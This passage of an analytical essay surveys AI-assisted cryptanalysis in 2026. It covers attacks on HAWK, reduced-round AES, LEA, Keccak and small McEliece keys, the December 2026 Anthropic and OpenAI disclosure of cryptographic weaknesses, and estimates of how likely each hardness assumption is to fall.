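Human experts had come close. In June a group that included Cong Ling posted an attack that would take only polynomial time if four plausible assumptions held. Saarinen tested it with AI models over 48 hours, using perhaps a few hundred prompts. One assumption was that a certain ideal would be principal (generated by a single element) about one time in n. Only one class of ideals contains the principal ones, and the number of classes rose from about 242 to 87,330 when n doubled from 8 to 16. None of the 51 trials at n = 16 succeeded, and Saarinen concluded that the attack does not take polynomial time. Ling had also proposed a related attack that halved the dimension. He wrote in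 July that AI had apparently outpaced his group in both cases.

The attack on HAWK is only modest evidence that AI could refute older assumptions. In May, NIST was still asking for more analysis of the problem underlying HAWK, and HAWK's designers already knew most of the ingredients of the attack.

### Ciphers, hashes and small keys

The table lists some of the main published results. The targets are weakened ciphers, a weakened hash function, small McEliece keys and HAWK-256, a small version of HAWK that its designers offered as a challenge.

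| Target | Best earlier result | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | Key recovery in about 2^64 steps | About 2^38 steps |
| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | Attacks from 2013 | 200 to 800 times faster, still impractical |
| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 steps | Fewer than 2^30 messages and under an hour on a desktop |
| Keccak with an 800-bit state, 6 of 22 rounds | Challenge open for 15 years | Two messages with the same 160-bit hash |
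| McEliece challenges | Level 83 by May 2024 | Level 252 in about six minutes on a laptop |

The AES attack saves time with a large table. Eve works out in advance how the middle rounds of the cipher can behave and stores a fingerprint of each possibility. She then guesses parts of the key, computes a fingerprint from encrypted messages, and looks for it in the table. Earlier attacks had to try all 256 values of one unknown byte and look up each result. Mythos found a fingerprint, which it called a Möbius Bridge, that is the same for all 256 values. This fingerprint takes longer to compute, but the model found other savings.

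Eve also needs the encryptions of 2^105 messages of her choice, which would take more than a trillion years to produce at a trillion messages a second. Because nobody can run the attack, two researchers spent nearly a month checking an idea that the model had found in a week.

The gain against LEA, a cipher for small devices, was far larger than the gain against AES. People have studied AES more than almost any other cipher, so an AI had less left to find. But Anthropic has no attack on the full 24 rounds of LEA. It reports a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of another cipher, Serpent, and gains of less than a factor of ten against Salsa20, Poseidon and SHA-1.

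*Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes thirteen practical results by AI agents against versions of Keccak, the design behind the hash standard SHA-3, and against hash functions built from AES-128. The models cost less than $1,000 to use, not counting the computers that ran the attacks. One attack on a seven-round AES hash took about nine seconds on a laptop.

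Liu and colleagues' agents tended to fail in two ways. Some gave up as soon as they read that an approach was blocked, as Mythos had at first with AES, while others wrote long derivations containing subtle mistakes. The researchers therefore had the agents start with versions small enough to break completely. A few lines of code can check whether two messages have the same hash, and a match is good evidence that the theory behind the attack is sound. The agents then moved to slightly harder versions.

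*CryptanalysisBench* (2026) measures AI models on 191 tasks. According to The Hacker News, five models each broke between 65 and 86 per cent of the easier schemes, and between six and twelve schemes at full strength. The models might have remembered published breaks for some of the easier schemes, so the researchers read records of the models' work. They found that the models often discovered different attacks or variants of the known ones.

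The McEliece result came from Saarinen's own experiments with AI. His attack uses linear algebra to find a copy of the field GF(2^m) hidden in the public key. The challenge levels measure the work needed for a crude brute-force search, so level 252 doesn't mean 252 bits of security. He recovered keys that correct only 9 to 11 errors, compared with at least 64 in Classic McEliece.

An August 2026 paper on autonomous cryptanalysis described breaks of eight constructions. Each flaw was in the construction rather than its underlying assumption, much as in Merkle-Hellman. Such flaws can be disastrous for a scheme's users, but they aren't evidence that the underlying problem is easy.

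### The disclosure of December 2026

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found them in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are "in the underlying mathematics", but the companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates. They said the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers, and pose no immediate threat to the public.

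The companies had already told the US government, which referred to the findings in a warning on December 2. The NSA urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, notes that officials did not say anyone had broken current encryption. The NSA and two other agencies said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The discovery may not be the only reason for the timing, because new purchases for those systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1.

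Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the discovery the next day. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery is new, valid and concerns algorithms "currently in use" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He wouldn't identify the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. He didn't expect criminals to be able to use the discovery.

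Valsorda based his inference about 256-bit elliptic curves on the NSA's list of what to look for. The list includes EdDSA, pairing-based cryptography (which mostly uses groups of about 256 bits), and elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. The NSA still allowed RSA and P-384 as temporary measures. Valsorda also reasoned that the attack must work on ordinary computers, because the agencies mentioned no advance in building quantum computers. He thinks the phrase "immediate and widespread" could describe an attack that is barely practical and too expensive for most organisations.

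Hurst replied that earlier NSA guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so he would expect the same list with or without a new attack. int08h reports a similar objection from Nadim Kobeissi, who pointed out that the NSA dropped P-256 from its recommended algorithms a decade ago. Hurst suspects the urgency instead arises because AI is getting better at mathematics and the government knows how slowly it replaces its own systems. For example, federal agencies had until December 2009 to deploy DNSSEC, a system of signatures for internet addresses, and some of their domains still lack it.

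The evidence about RSA is more reassuring. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048. In *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), Steven Bellovin infers from the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA that AI systems have made no progress on factoring. That acceptance is reasonable evidence against a practical attack, but the NSA wouldn't have changed its advice because of a galactic factoring algorithm, which would beat known methods only on numbers too large to matter in practice.

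The disclosure is stronger evidence than the HAWK case that AI can find mathematical weaknesses in systems people already use. But outsiders can't tell whether it refutes a hardness assumption, and even a practical attack need not refute one. The word "separately" suggests that other laboratories could make similar discoveries, though the companies didn't say whether they had found the same weakness.

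### Which problems people expect to survive

In July the cryptographer Matthew Green called this a good time for AI to become skilled at breaking cryptography. He reasoned that the world is already replacing its public-key systems, so AI could help show which of the problems underlying the new systems are sound. He acknowledged that we might live in Minicrypt, a world where secure public-key cryptography is impossible, and then there would be no secure replacement.

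His hope also depends on the testing happening early enough. Whitehouse said in December that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 per cent of British internet traffic. Anthropic had published its attack on structured lattices three days earlier. That attack is impractical, but a practical one published then would have come after most of the traffic had moved to post-quantum encryption.

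AI Frontiers and others take the possibility of a general collapse seriously. In Ling's worst case, AI breaks every cryptosystem people have designed. There is little evidence of this so far for ciphers and hashes. The AI attacks work on versions with fewer rounds, and designers can add more. Even if AI broke every existing cipher, a secure one could still exist. A collapse of public-key encryption is easier to imagine, because it has only a few well-studied families.

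Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, is more worried about structured problems. He argues that structured lattices contain patterns, and that AI is exceptionally good at spotting patterns. He recommends using more hash-based cryptography alongside lattices. (He is chief executive of StarkWare and helped invent the STARK proof system, which relies on hashes.)

Ben-Sasson's argument about patterns is too loose. Saarinen distinguishes training a neural network on ciphertexts, which looks for patterns in data, from using a language model to study how an algorithm works. The HAWK attack took the second approach and uses symmetries that a mathematician can write down. But the attacks on HAWK, structured lattices and McEliece's disguise still support Ben-Sasson's conclusion, because they all exploited extra structure.

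Hashes can't replace key exchange, though. If practical attacks broke every structured problem, internet users would be about as badly off as people in Minicrypt, the hypothetical world where one-way functions exist but public-key cryptography doesn't.

### Estimates for each assumption

The ratings below are judgements about what a mathematician far better than any human could do. They concern new results, beyond those of 2026.

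| Assumption | Chance of a new refutation | Most likely form | What would change the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way functions exist | Very low | A fast general method for NP problems | 3-SAT in about 2^(√n) steps with small constants |
| Finding an AES-128 key takes about 2^128 steps | Low, beyond a few bits | A small saving on the full cipher | A large saving on eight or more rounds |
| Decoding random codes takes exponential time | Low to moderate | A slightly subexponential algorithm | A sharp fall in the exponent |
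| Unstructured LWE is hard | Moderate | A slightly subexponential or quantum algorithm | A dihedral coset algorithm that needs only polynomially many states |
| Factoring takes L(1/3) time | Moderate | A lower exponent, perhaps only for huge numbers | A sieve that works with much smaller numbers |
| Module lattices are hard | High for quantum attacks | A quantum attack that slows down less as the rank rises | An attack on ordinary computers that uses the ring |
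| 256-bit elliptic curves offer 128 bits of security | High, if Valsorda is right | A large saving that leaves the problem exponential in practice | A published attack, or a solved challenge that took far less work than Pollard's rho |
| McEliece's disguise is secure | High | Key recovery with less work than decoding | A recovered key close to the sizes in use |

The chance of a practical break is lower in every row. With module lattices, for example, someone would also have to build a large quantum computer.

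Factoring is the hardest case to judge. Few people specialise in it, and a mathematician who could search much more widely might find a source of small or unusually smooth numbers. But whole numbers have less algebraic structure to exploit than the polynomials that made discrete logarithms easy in small-characteristic fields. Even an algorithm with a lower exponent in its running time wouldn't necessarily threaten a 2,048-bit key.

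Elliptic curves have the most uncertain practical security. If the rumoured attack that Cook discusses is real, users could recover by moving to P-384. A general attack that also made P-384 impractical would be far worse.

AES shows why the ratings for symmetric cryptography are low. After a week of work and a billion tokens of output, Mythos had made little progress even against a version reduced to seven rounds. A different model might do much better. Even a complete break of AES would show only that AES is not a one-way function, not that no one-way functions exist.

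Outsiders may not learn of events that would change these estimates. int08h quotes a report in The Information that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions might break cryptography. He mentioned factoring, discrete logarithms, lattices and satisfiability. If staff follow his instruction, a year without new attacks from OpenAI will be only weak evidence that its models can't find them.

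Decisions by organisations that may know more can be indirect evidence of a weakness. Google's Chrome team plans to stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on March 15, 2027, according to int08h. That makes a serious weakness more plausible, but a browser maker has good reason to drop a suspect curve before anyone proves it weak.
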